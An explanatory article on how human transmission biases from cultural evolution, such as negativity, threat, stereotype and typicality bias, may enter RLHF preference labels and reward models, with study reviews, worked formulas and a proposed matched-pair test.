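# How evolved transmission biases distort human feedback used to train AI

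## What are transmission biases, and how does human feedback become a reward?

A transmission bias is a tendency to adopt or pass on some kinds of information more readily than others. The term comes from cultural evolution, a field that treats changes in what people know, believe and do as an evolutionary process, in which learning from others plays the role that inheritance plays in biology. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on human judgements. People compare a language model's answers, and engineers use their choices as a target for further training.

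If people favour bad news when they retell a story, or believe a claim more readily because a respected person made it, they may do the same when they compare a chatbot's answers, and training could then build these biases into the model. Nobody appears to have traced a single such bias from the judgements to the finished model, so the argument has to rest on separate studies that each cover part of the process.

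### Content and context

A content bias depends on the information itself, while a context bias depends on the circumstances of learning, especially who shares the information and how many other people already agree with it. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* illustrates context bias with the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar town who looks for a restaurant that is already full.

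Stubbersfield (2022), in *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission*, reviews the main content biases, which fill most of this table.

| Bias | Type | What people adopt or pass on more readily |
|---|---|---|
| Negativity | content | bad news over good news |
| Threat | content | information about dangers |
| Emotion | content | material that stirs strong feeling, such as disgust |
| Social | content | information about people's dealings with one another |
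| Stereotype consistency | content | whatever fits a stereotype the culture already holds |
| Minimally counterintuitive | content | ideas that break one or two ordinary expectations, such as a statue that hears prayers |
| Prestige | context | what people whom others respect say or do |
| Success | context | what people who visibly do well say or do |
| Conformity | context | what the majority says or does |

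Threat bias covers a narrower class of information than negativity bias. News of a football defeat is negative but endangers nobody, while a notice about contaminated water is both negative and a warning. Success bias leads people to copy the hunter with the most meat, whereas prestige bias leads them to copy the hunter others respect and listen to, who may or may not get the best results. AI research adds typicality bias, a preference for more familiar or predictable text when two answers are equally good.

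Much of the evidence on content biases comes from transmission chains, experiments in which each participant retells what the previous one produced. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, compares them to the game of broken telephone. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, ran 15 such chains of up to ten people each. The first person read media articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, then discussed triclosan with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on. In one typical chain, the first conversation contained 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next conversation and three reached the last, all distorted. Across the chains, reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones, so the little that remained was increasingly about harm.

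Some of that is probably negativity bias, but these participants were also fairly worried to begin with. In the simulation that Moussaïd and colleagues matched to the experiment, their average starting risk perception was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants who rated the risk higher also tended to drop more of the reassuring statements. So the chains may have amplified an existing opinion about this one chemical as well as any general bias towards bad news. Listeners also moved about 45% of the way from their own view towards the message they heard. On that estimate, a person who starts at 0.5 and hears a message in which 80% of the evaluative statements are negative ends up at roughly 0.64 before passing on their own message.

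A known weakness of transmission chains is that people in real life hear things repeatedly and from several sources. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, accept this criticism but defend the simplicity of chains because it lets experimenters isolate one variable at a time. Chains are also hard to apply to AI feedback because they don't separate the effects of noticing, remembering and choosing what to say, and a person comparing two answers on a screen may need very little memory.

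### Why such biases might have evolved

The usual explanation for negativity and threat bias starts from the idea that missing a real threat usually does more harm than believing in a false one. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, compare the mind to a smoke detector. No affordable detector is perfectly accurate, so a sensible manufacturer accepts the nuisance of false alarms over burnt toast to reduce the risk of missing a deadly fire.

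Suppose a warning is true with probability p, ignoring a true warning causes a loss of M, and heeding a false one causes a loss of F. Heeding the warning has the smaller expected loss whenever (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, or equivalently when p is greater than F / (F + M). If a snakebite is 99 times as bad as a needless detour, the warning is worth heeding at any probability above 1 in 100. Fessler and colleagues argue that tips about benefits don't, in general, have this imbalance. Chasing a false tip wastes effort and missing a true one loses an opportunity, and either loss can be larger. Natural selection should therefore have favoured people who believe warnings more easily than tips. Psychologists call this general reasoning error management theory, which *Sharing conspiracy theories and staying in power* credits to Haselton and Buss.

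Strictly, the inequality is about acting on a warning, and a person can take the detour without believing in the snake. The argument therefore needs the extra premise that people act on warnings because they believe them.

Fessler and colleagues found, as they had predicted, that people believed a fact more when it was worded to stress a hazard than when it was worded to stress a benefit. They wrote each of ten facts in two ways, one stressing the share of people harmed by an activity and the other stressing the share who get its benefit unharmed. They told 202 American volunteers that the statements came from news media and asked how likely each was to be true, on a scale from 1 to 7. The hazard versions averaged 4.74 and the benefit versions 4.34. Judging single statements is closer to a labeller's task than retelling is. The study doesn't show where the difference comes from, because a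 habit learned from parents or the evening news would produce the same numbers.

The explanation for context biases starts with the danger of learning alone. *Cultural Evolution* (2015), a handbook chapter, gives the example of the Franklin expedition, the best-equipped in the history of British polar exploration, whose members all died in an area where local foragers had lived for almost a thousand years. Trial and error is a poor way to learn to survive in the Arctic. Copying others helps only if the learner picks someone worth copying. Because people's results are often hard to observe, learners can instead judge whom to copy by how much others respect them.

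Experiments partly support this. Derex and colleagues report that participants follow prestige only when it reliably signals success, and only when they cannot see the success directly. Both conditions fit the theory, but they also fit a simpler explanation, in which people work out whom to copy to reach a goal and have no special tendency towards prestige. Chellappoo, a philosopher of science, argues that two studies that others cite as evidence of prestige bias cannot clearly separate these explanations.

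### Evolved or learned?

The main evidence for an evolved negativity bias is how early and how widely it appears. *How COVID-19 News Affect Older Adults’ Mental Health* cites studies in which young infants attend to and learn from negative information far more than positive information. It also describes the rival view, that people acquire the bias from a community that feels threatened, and quotes a definition of the bias as based on "both innate predispositions and experience".

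The most useful evidence on how widespread negativity bias is comes from Soroka, Fournier and Nir's *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, which reports an experiment in 17 countries on six continents. Earlier work had relied on small British and American samples. In this experiment, people's skin conductance and heart rate variability were higher, on average, during negative news stories than during positive ones. But the difference was not statistically significant in every country, and individuals varied a great deal, according to *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*, from the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research.

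In other comparisons, the preference weakens or changes with the culture. Stubbersfield cites an experiment in which Russians paid more attention to negative material than Americans did. *Cross-cultural differences in emotional selection on transmission of information* (Eriksson, Coultas and de Barra, 2016) reports that Americans favoured stories with rats and maggots and that Indians did not. In four follow-up studies, Indian participants tended to respond less than Americans to disgusting content and more to happy surprises and good news, such as the opening of a new public facility.

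How much people copy also varies. In *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* (2015), Mesoudi, Chang and colleagues had 292 students design virtual arrowheads, either by trial and error or by copying a demonstrator whose score they could see. In the first two rounds, the odds that a student in mainland China would copy were more than twice those for a British student. Students in Hong Kong, and Chinese students who had moved to Britain, behaved like the British students. Mesoudi and colleagues attribute this to contact with Western culture. But the immigrants had been in Britain for only a year or two, and nearly all came from China's three largest cities. The mainland group studied in a smaller, more traditional city, so city life could explain some of the difference. In either case, genes are an unlikely explanation.

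The cultural differences rule out a fixed bias of the same strength in everyone, but they don't refute the evolutionary account, because an evolved tendency can adjust to circumstances. Fessler and colleagues found that people who think the world is dangerous were the most ready to believe warnings, as one would expect if the tendency adjusts in this way. Some researchers suspect that even basic capacities such as imitation are products of culture, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists as an open debate. An evolved origin is a reasonable hypothesis for the negativity and threat biases, and a weaker one for the prestige bias. For AI feedback, the variation may matter more than the origin, because the choice of labellers could change which biases enter the data.

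### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to wash with antibacterial soap every day, and the model writes two answers. Answer A opens with possible harms and answer B opens with reassurance. A labeller, a person who judges model answers to produce training data, rates the pair on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow a tie. As Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, engineers commonly reduce the rating to a choice between A and B before training, and "chosen" means only that the labeller judged that answer better than the other, though both may be wrong.

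The choice goes into the preference data, which records the answers labellers chose but not their reasons. The entry is the same whether the labeller picked A because the harms were real and relevant or because warnings seem more believable.

Engineers then use these records to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. It is usually a language model altered to put out a single number instead of text. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which, as Sun, Shen and Ton point out, has served since the 1950s to rate players in board games and sports:

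P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If r(A) is 1.2 and r(B) is 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69. The reward model therefore predicts that a labeller will choose A about 69% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same result.

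Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.37 if the labeller chose A and 1.17 if the labeller chose B, so a choice of B leads to a larger correction. If 55 of 100 labellers chose A for this pair, the best-fitting difference in scores would be the logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. A slight preference among the labellers thus gives A a small but definite bonus. Because the reward model has to generalise across many thousands of pairs, the bonus can attach to any feature that the chosen answers tend to share.

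The last stage uses the reward model in place of the labellers. The language model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The cycle then repeats with new prompts. This process could move the model far from the text it originally produced, so engineers subtract a penalty that grows as its probabilities drift from those of the base model. "Base model" here means the language model just before training against a reward begins, although many engineers use the term for an earlier stage, before the model has learned to follow instructions. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a heavier penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point but leaves it less room to increase its reward. The weight of the penalty therefore helps control optimisation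 pressure, which is how strongly training or selection pushes a model towards high-reward answers. It also helps control how much a small bias in the labels can grow.

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022, set the pattern for later models. Its training used about 10,000 examples to teach the model to follow instructions, 33,000 prompts with compared answers for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for the final stage. Training now has more steps. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a larger process that also rewards models for answers a computer can check, as in mathematics. Some methods train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. AI systems now supply many of the comparisons, and outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI judgements used to train the latest models. Human preference has the most influence on matters that cannot be checked automatically, such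 as tone, emphasis and how much to warn.

### What "bias" means

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains "bias" in cultural evolution as "nonrandom". A transmission bias is the direction in which people's copying departs from chance. The term doesn't imply a fault, so believing a true warning about a poisonous plant can be an example of threat bias, and a very useful one.

Statisticians use "bias" more strictly. A procedure has statistical bias if it misses the true value in a consistent direction, so the term applies only when there is a true value. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer the soap answer that opens with harms. A reward model that predicts 60% has no statistical bias as an estimate of what labellers choose. But if the engineers wanted to know which answer describes the risk more accurately, and the reassuring answer does, the same scores are wrong. They will be wrong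 in the same direction whenever labellers overvalue a warning.

In public debate about AI, "bias" mostly means unfair treatment of people or groups. A reward model that gave lower scores to answers written in a minority dialect would be biased in that sense, even if it predicted its labellers' choices perfectly. A transmission bias, such as a preference for bad news about soap, need not be unfair to anyone.

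## Does judging an answer call on the same biases as retelling a story?

Retelling a story depends on memory, while comparing two answers requires very little memory. Findings about stories therefore apply to AI feedback mainly where the bias comes from what people notice, believe or choose.

### Three phases of transmission

Eriksson and Coultas (2014), in *Corpses, maggots, poodles and rats*, divide transmission into three phases. In the choose-to-receive phase, a person decides whether to read or listen to something. In encode-and-retrieve, the person stores it in memory and later recalls it. In choose-to-transmit, the person decides whether to pass it on. A story can do well in one phase and badly in another. For example, someone may click on a revolting headline and remember the details for years, but never tell anyone about them.

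The experiments used urban legends, each written in two versions, one more disgusting than the other. In one legend that Stubbersfield and Tehrani quote in *The Never Ending Story*, Jasmine goes back to clean her kitchen and finds maggots in the flour she has used. In the milder version, she tastes the cake mix and it is better than ever.

One experiment tested memory alone, with an ordinary transmission chain, and the disgusting versions survived better. In the experiments on choice, reported in *Urban Legend Propagation* (Miller, 2018), eighty people recruited online each read four stories and rated how likely they were to pass them on. They were generally reluctant to share, with a baseline of −0.86 in the statistical model, but a disgusting story added 0.79, which cancelled most of the reluctance.

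Another 80 people worked in 40 two-step chains. The first person chose which of four stories to read and which of those to pass on, and the second person did the same with the stories they received. The stories stayed in writing, so nobody had to remember them. After four rounds of choices, no low-disgust story remained in any chain. This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the number of high-disgust stories also fell at every step.

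If every bias behaved like this, the phase would hardly matter and the analogy with labelling would be fairly safe. But the two cake stories differ in more than disgust, since maggots in the flour are also bad news, a health hazard and a surprise. Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn also point out in *Chicken Tumours and a Fishy Revenge* that Eriksson and Coultas's participants gave amusement and surprise higher pass-along ratings than anger, sadness, fear or disgust.

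Other biases do seem to depend on the phase. In *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex*, Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn (2015) ran 20 chains of three people, who read urban legends and a dull text about the formation of Cheddar Gorge, then retyped them from memory. People recalled legends about social relationships best, legends about physical survival less well, and the gorge text worst. Thirty other participants ranked the legends by how much they wanted to read them and to pass them on, and the social legends had no significant advantage over the survival legends. However, a study of 30 people could easily miss a moderate difference. The ranking task also had no neutral text, so people might still prefer both kinds of legend to ordinary information.

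Acerbi comes closest to comparing memory and choice directly, because both experiments used the same stories. Each story had a neutral version and a version with one negative, threatening or disgusting detail. In the retelling experiment, 1,080 British participants passed the stories along 360 chains of three people. They preserved more of a story when it contained the negative or threatening detail, but the disgusting detail made no clear difference. Another 1,200 people read the stories and said whether they would share them on social media. The negative detail raised the odds of sharing by about 90% when people imagined posting anonymously and by about 83% when they imagined posting to friends. The threatening detail had no clear effect, and the disgusting one slightly reduced willingness to share anonymously.

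On these results, negativity bias doesn't depend on memory, which is the finding that matters for labelling. Threat bias may depend on it, though the best estimate was still a 26% increase in the odds of anonymous sharing, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Acerbi used only one story for each bias. The experiment also compared bad news with neutral news, so it doesn't show that people prefer bad news to good.

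### What a labeller does and doesn't do

A labeller comparing two answers can normally see both on the screen and never has to reproduce either. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* notes that sharing a post also requires no memorising or repetition. A bias that works mainly by making information memorable should therefore have little effect on labels.

Memory still has some influence. With long answers, a labeller may compare the second with a general impression of the first instead of scrolling back. Anyone judging a claim about antibacterial soap also draws on what they have already heard about it. If alarming facts were more likely than others to be passed on, as they were in the triclosan chains of Moussaïd and colleagues, what the labeller has heard will be disproportionately alarming.

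Labellers don't usually choose which answers they receive, but they pay more attention to some sentences than to others. Stubbersfield reviews studies in which people process negatively worded statements faster than neutral ones and find negative images more quickly. But noticing a sentence doesn't mean approving of it, so a labeller who spots a warning first may reward it or mark the answer down for needless alarm.

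This scheme has no separate phase for belief, which makes it awkward to apply to labellers. They often have to judge whether an answer is accurate, and the hazard bias that Fessler and colleagues found affects what people believe. Stubbersfield also cites an experiment by Boyer and Parren in which people judged a source more competent if it mentioned a threat.

Judging an answer most closely resembles the choose-to-transmit phase. A labeller's choice helps determine which answers other people get from the model, much as a person's decision to share a story determines what their friends will read.

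The next table summarizes Stubbersfield's review and the experiments above. Its last column is a prediction that nobody appears to have tested on labels for all five kinds of content.

| Content | Attention and choosing to read | Memory and retelling | Choosing to pass on | Likely effect on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | good evidence for attention, little on what people choose to read | good evidence, with exceptions | mixed, and dependent on the audience | moderate, through attention and belief |
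| Threat | good evidence for attention, with large individual differences | good evidence, though weaker than for social content | contradictory | moderate, mainly through belief |
| Social | little direct evidence | strong evidence | no advantage over survival content in one small study | weak |
| Stereotype-consistent | conflicting | individuals often recall violations better, but chains drift towards the stereotype | good evidence when people address someone | uncertain |
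| Counterintuitive | no direct evidence | good evidence, if the idea fits the story | no direct evidence | weakest |

The negative row has exceptions because the strength of an emotion can matter more than whether it is negative. In the *Chicken Tumours* experiment, Stubbersfield and colleagues had 120 people recall four legends along chains of three. Legends that stirred strong emotion survived much better, and whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant made no significant difference.

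The bias towards stereotypes seems to depend on why people retell a story. Stubbersfield describes an experiment by Lyons and Kashima in which chains favoured stereotype-consistent details when participants thought they were communicating with someone, but not when they simply recalled the story. A labeller writes no message, so this source of the bias may be absent. Labellers may still choose an answer because it fits a stereotype they believe.

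Stubbersfield suggests that negativity and threat biases operate mainly in attention and memory, whereas biases towards positive and stereotype-consistent content operate mainly in sharing. Consistent with this, Altay and Mercier found in an experiment that positive wording made people more willing to share arguments for vaccination but did not make the arguments more memorable. The expected bias in labels therefore depends on the question the labeller is answering. A labeller judging whether an answer is true may favour a warning, while one judging whether they would pass it on may favour good news. However, negative content also had an advantage in Acerbi's sharing results, which counts against a simple version of this split.

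### How labelling differs from sharing

People who share a story follow their own taste, but labellers usually work from written guidelines. A guideline that rewards accuracy could suppress a preference for alarming answers, while one that rewards caution could create that preference in people who didn't have it. Labellers may also interpret the same guideline differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that one labeller may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as practical. The labeller who looks for emotional support will probably rate a frightening answer more harshly than the other two would.

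Acerbi paid participants, as employers pay labellers, but the participants could decline to share and usually did. They agreed to share on 482 of 1,800 occasions when anonymous and on 322 of 1,800 when the audience was friends. A labeller who has to pick A or B can't decline. Labellers paid for each completed comparison also have a reason to decide quickly, and if the employer checks whether labellers agree with each other, they have a reason to guess what others will choose.

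Showing two answers side by side could strengthen or weaken the bias. Acerbi showed each person only one version of a story. When both versions are visible, the alarming detail stands out, which might make it more persuasive, but a careful labeller might also notice that the two answers contain the same facts. Researchers also cannot assume that a preference found in separate ratings will reappear in a direct choice. Ghafouri and colleagues cite classic experiments in which people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option the higher score.

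The last difference is that a labeller judges on behalf of a user, typically a stranger. In research by Fay and colleagues that Stubbersfield reviews, people favoured negative content when the listener was absent but not when the listener was present, perhaps because they wanted to make a good impression. A labeller working alone also has no listener present, which suggests that labellers would favour negative content. But according to Stubbersfield, participants in *Individual Choose-to-Transmit Decisions* (van Leeuwen, Parren and Miton, 2018) preferred to share positive stories with strangers and kept negative ones for friends, which suggests that labellers would favour positive content. Only an experiment on labelling can settle which result applies.

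### Judgements with no preference behind them

A preference for warnings should have the most influence when the labeller has no other reason to choose. People will answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. In 1964, Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question varied almost at random from one time to the next. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

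Ghafouri and colleagues apply the idea to preference data and distinguish non-attitudes from three other kinds of response. A genuine preference stays fairly stable when someone repeats or rewords the question. The labeller assembles a constructed preference on the spot from whatever considerations are most noticeable. A measurement artifact comes from a problem such as confusing instructions or careless reading.

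Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a collection of ratings of AI conversations, for cases where the same person had rated near-identical exchanges. In 136 of 683 cases, the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One labeller rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the greeting ratings as a non-attitude, because the exchange offers almost nothing to have a preference about. They treat the Kanye ratings as a constructed preference, because the labeller could see the same answer as balanced or as evasive.

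Of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These figures don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole, because all 44 cases already had ratings that differed by at least 15 points. The classification also depends partly on how trivial the content is, so the greetings were almost certain to be classified as non-attitudes.

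PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, is a cleaner test of wording. For three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The dataset's headline figure of 36% inconsistency is less useful because four of the seven prompt pairs actually differed in harmfulness.

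Random answers would mostly cancel out across many labellers. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent labellers' answers do not, because the less consistent half of the PluriHarms labellers rated content about 13 points less harmful than the other half did. Excluding the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. However, part of the link between inconsistency and lower harm ratings may be arithmetic. A person who rates almost everything above 90 will rarely give two ratings 15 points apart, and so will look both consistent and severe.

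The sigmoid formula from the previous section shows why weak preferences leave room for bias. Let d be how much better the labeller thinks answer A is on its merits, and let b be the extra pull of a feature such as a warning:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(d + b)

Suppose b is 0.4. If the answers seem equally good, d is 0 and the warning raises the chance of choosing A from 50% to about 60%. If A is clearly better and d is 3, the same warning raises it only from about 95% to 97%. The effect should therefore be largest when the answers seem about equally good or the labeller has no real opinion on the question.

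Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions, which would expose many non-attitudes. But it would miss a steady transmission bias, because a labeller who always prefers the more alarming answer would pass a consistency check.

### How to test whether a model has inherited a bias

A better test uses a matched pair, two answers of equal quality that differ only in the feature being tested. The cake stories would make a poor pair because they differ in so many ways. To test negative wording, suppose someone asks whether a soap is safe for daily use. Answer A says that 4 of every 100 daily users develop a rash, and answer B says that 96 of every 100 do not. The answers are otherwise identical, and a reader can work out either number from the other. Because a rash is also a hazard, this pair tests negativity and threat together. A pair about late and punctual trains would test negativity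 with much less danger.

A model has inherited a transmission bias from its labellers if the labels favour the feature associated with that bias in matched pairs, the reward model reproduces that preference on new pairs, and training makes the feature more common in the model's answers. The numbers below are invented to show how this test would work.

To check the labels, researchers write 1,000 such pairs on different health questions and show each to one labeller, with the harm-stressing answer first in half of them. A split of 560 to 440 in favour of the harm-stressing answer would rarely arise by chance, and it corresponds to a score difference of about 0.24 in the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers leave any instruction to favour caution out of the guidelines, because otherwise the result may only show that labellers followed instructions.

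To check the reward model, the researchers train one on these labels together with ordinary preference data. They train a second on the same data, but with a coin toss deciding the winner of each matched pair. Both then score 200 new pairs on topics that the matched training pairs didn't cover. If the harm-stressing answers score 0.20 higher on average with the first model and 0.05 higher with the second, the labels on the matched pairs account for about 0.15 of the 0.20 lead. Without the second model, the researchers might attribute to the labellers a tendency that the reward model would have had anyway.

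The last step is to train two copies of the base model with the same settings, one against each reward model, and give both 1,000 new health questions. Suppose the base model stresses harm in 30% of its answers. If that share rises to 41% with the labellers' choices and to 33% with the coin tosses, the labels on the matched pairs account for about 8 of the 11 percentage points. If it rises to 41% in both, the labellers' choices on those pairs did not cause the increase, and the researchers should look at the base model and the rest of the training data.

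## Do labellers favour familiar, stereotypical or social content?

Labellers seem to favour familiar text, although part of this may be a preference for clear writing. The evidence on stereotypes, gossip and strange ideas comes mostly from people retelling stories from memory, so it supports only weak predictions about labels.

### Stereotypes

In *Maintaining cultural stereotypes in the serial reproduction of narratives*, Kashima (2000) passed a story about a man and a woman along chains of five people. Some of the characters' behaviour fitted gender stereotypes and some went against them. People early in a chain sometimes reproduced more of the details that went against the stereotypes, but towards the end, the details that fitted them had survived better in every condition. Kashima's later review, *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* (2014), places the early advantage in the first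 and second retellings.

Kashima's explanation for the reversal is that groups tend to retain what their members already share. A detail that one person finds odd and memorable may not stand out to the next, but everyone in the chain knows the stereotype.

A labeller is like the first person in the chain, because they read the answer as the model wrote it. Kashima's results from early in the chain therefore give no reason to expect a single labeller to favour stereotypes, and some reason to expect the opposite. Pooled labels might more closely resemble the end of a chain. If a hundred labellers each like a different unconventional detail but share one idea of what a nurse is like, their individual tastes will mostly cancel out in the reward model and the shared idea will remain. The analogy is loose, because each retelling replaces the one before it, whereas labels are added together.

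Other experiments had similar results at the end of their chains. *Transmitting stereotype-relevant information in conversation* describes two studies in which Chinese undergraduates retold material face to face, with ten chains of four people in each study. One used a research report about the men of the Tchambuli, a people of Papua New Guinea, and the other used a fictional story about a football player. In both, people passed on more of the details that fitted the stereotype.

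Those students knew they were talking to someone, whereas the students in the first experiment of *Many Mickles Make a Muckle* (Dallimore, Smith and colleagues, 2024) didn't know that their answers would be passed on. The experiment had 64 students in 16 chains of four, and whatever one student remembered became the study material for the next. Each student tried to learn the character traits of eight women and eight men shown in photographs. At the start, everyone in the photographs had two stereotypically feminine traits, such as "caring", two stereotypically masculine ones, such as "arrogant", and two neutral ones. The women as a group had exactly the same traits as the men.

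The traits still drifted towards the stereotypes. The evidence was patchy in this experiment and stronger in two others, where the photographs showed people in stereotypically feminine or masculine occupations. So memory alone can produce the bias, whereas Lyons and Kashima had found it only when people thought they were communicating. Neither memory nor the belief that one is communicating applies well to a labeller.

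A third possible cause does apply to labellers. Kashima's review cites evidence that people pass on stereotypical details because they think most of their group accepts the stereotype, and because common ground strengthens social ties. Labellers whose employers check for agreement have a similar reason to favour what they think others accept. If this is how the bias works, it should be stronger where employers reward agreement and weaker where they ask for a personal opinion.

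### Gossip and other social content

Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar (2006), in *A bias for social information in human cultural transmission*, tested the idea that human intelligence evolved largely to deal with other people. If so, people should be especially good at passing on information about relationships. The researchers sent several kinds of text along chains of people and counted how many of the original statements each person recalled. Participants passed on more of the gossip, defined as information about intense relationships between other people, and did so more accurately than they passed on information about one person's behaviour or the physical environment.

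Gossip also tends to make a better story, so a second experiment controlled for how coherent each text was, and the advantage remained. Participants retained everyday social interactions as well as gossip, which suggests that the advantage comes from the relationships rather than the scandal.

All of this evidence concerns memory, but some of the bias might still affect labellers through what they pay attention to. Stubbersfield cites research in which people were more interested in someone's morality than in their competence.

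Suppose two answers explain inheritance tax with the same sums, but one uses two sisters who quarrel over their mother's house and the other uses "taxpayer A" and "taxpayer B". If social bias affects labels, labellers should choose the answer about the sisters slightly more than half the time. This preference should be stronger when they rate a long conversation at the end and have to rely on memory. But a guideline that rewards brevity could reverse it, because the explanation doesn't need the quarrel.

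### Ideas that break expectations

Counterintuitive ideas break expectations about whole categories, such as persons, animals or objects. In an experiment by Norenzayan and colleagues that Stubbersfield reviews, people learned lists that mixed ordinary and counterintuitive ideas in different proportions. They best recalled lists with a few counterintuitive ideas among mostly ordinary ones. The successful folktales of the Brothers Grimm follow the same pattern, typically with two or three counterintuitive ideas each. Upal found that such ideas help only when they make the text more coherent.

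A labeller judging a factual answer should mark a talking statue as a mistake. For fiction, we would expect from the experiment that labellers prefer stories with a few impossible things to stories with none or a dozen. This prediction depends on the large assumption that people also like what they remember.

Counterintuitive ideas are also not always surprising. Stubbersfield gives the example of a ghost passing through a wall, which breaks ordinary physics but is what people who know about ghosts expect. A language model trained on ghost stories would probably predict it easily too.

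### Familiar text

For familiar text there is evidence from preference data itself. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, wanted to explain why trained chatbots give such similar answers when asked the same thing repeatedly. They propose that labellers reward an answer partly for being typical, and write the reward as:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r_true is the answer's true usefulness, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model would write that answer, and ε is noise. The base model was trained on a large amount of text, so its probabilities roughly measure how familiar the answer would seem to a reader. Familiarity doesn't affect the reward if α is zero, but if α is positive, the more predictable of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

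To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. For each answer, they calculated the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). They fitted the Bradley-Terry model to see whether the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They did this with two base models, and repeated it on all 28,283 pairs, adjusting statistically for correctness.

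| Pairs | Base model | α | Odds ratio for a lead of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 | 1.42 |
| Same correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.65 | 1.47 |
| All, adjusted | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 | 1.80 |
| All, adjusted | GLM 4.5 | 0.49 | 1.83 |

An odds ratio of 1.42 means that an answer with a typical lead in predictability wins about 59% of the time, a moderate bias. In the full set, α is smaller but the odds ratio is larger because those pairs differ more in predictability.

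Equally correct responses can still differ in quality. A muddled sentence is harder to predict and less helpful than a clear one, so the estimate of α will include the effect of clarity and of any other merit that makes text more predictable.

Some of α could also be a preference for longer answers. Earlier work cited in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that length correlates with preference labels, and short texts can look unpredictable because the first few words of a text are the hardest to predict. When *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) scored stories without their prompts, a "story" consisting of the single word "Silence" was rated highly surprising. *Verbalized Sampling* scores answers together with their prompts, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

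Zhang and colleagues also took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and checked how often five smaller base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The models did so 51.6% to 61.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This is weaker evidence, because the test doesn't control for quality and better answers may simply be more probable. GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets, and another mixes sources. Agreement was lowest on human comparisons of summaries, between 51.6% and 56.4%.

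Together, the results make it likely that labellers favour predictable answers among equally correct ones. It is less certain that they show typicality bias, which means favouring predictable answers among equally good ones.

### Why a taste for the familiar narrows a model's answers

Let β be the weight of the penalty for drifting away from the base model. Without typicality bias, the ideal result of training is a model that gives each answer its base probability multiplied by exp(r_true / β). Adding α log π_ref to the reward multiplies this again by exp(α log π_ref / β), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. The result, as derived in *Verbalized Sampling*, is:

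π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, so they differ only in their base probabilities. An exponent above 1 then shifts probability from the less likely answers to the more likely ones.

Suppose a base model produces three equally good jokes about coffee 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, γ is 6.7, and the trained model would produce the first joke about 97% of the time and the third almost never. A modest preference in the labels would nearly eliminate two of the three jokes.

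The formula in this calculation applies α to the log-probability of the whole answer, but α was estimated from the average per token, which for a 20-token joke is one-twentieth of the total. If all three jokes have 20 tokens, the exponent that matches the estimate is 1 + 0.57 / (0.1 × 20), or about 1.29, and the first joke's probability rises from 50% to only about 55%. The effect is smaller for longer answers. The formula correctly shows that typicality bias narrows a model's output, but the measured preference looks too weak to explain a chatbot that tells the same joke every time.

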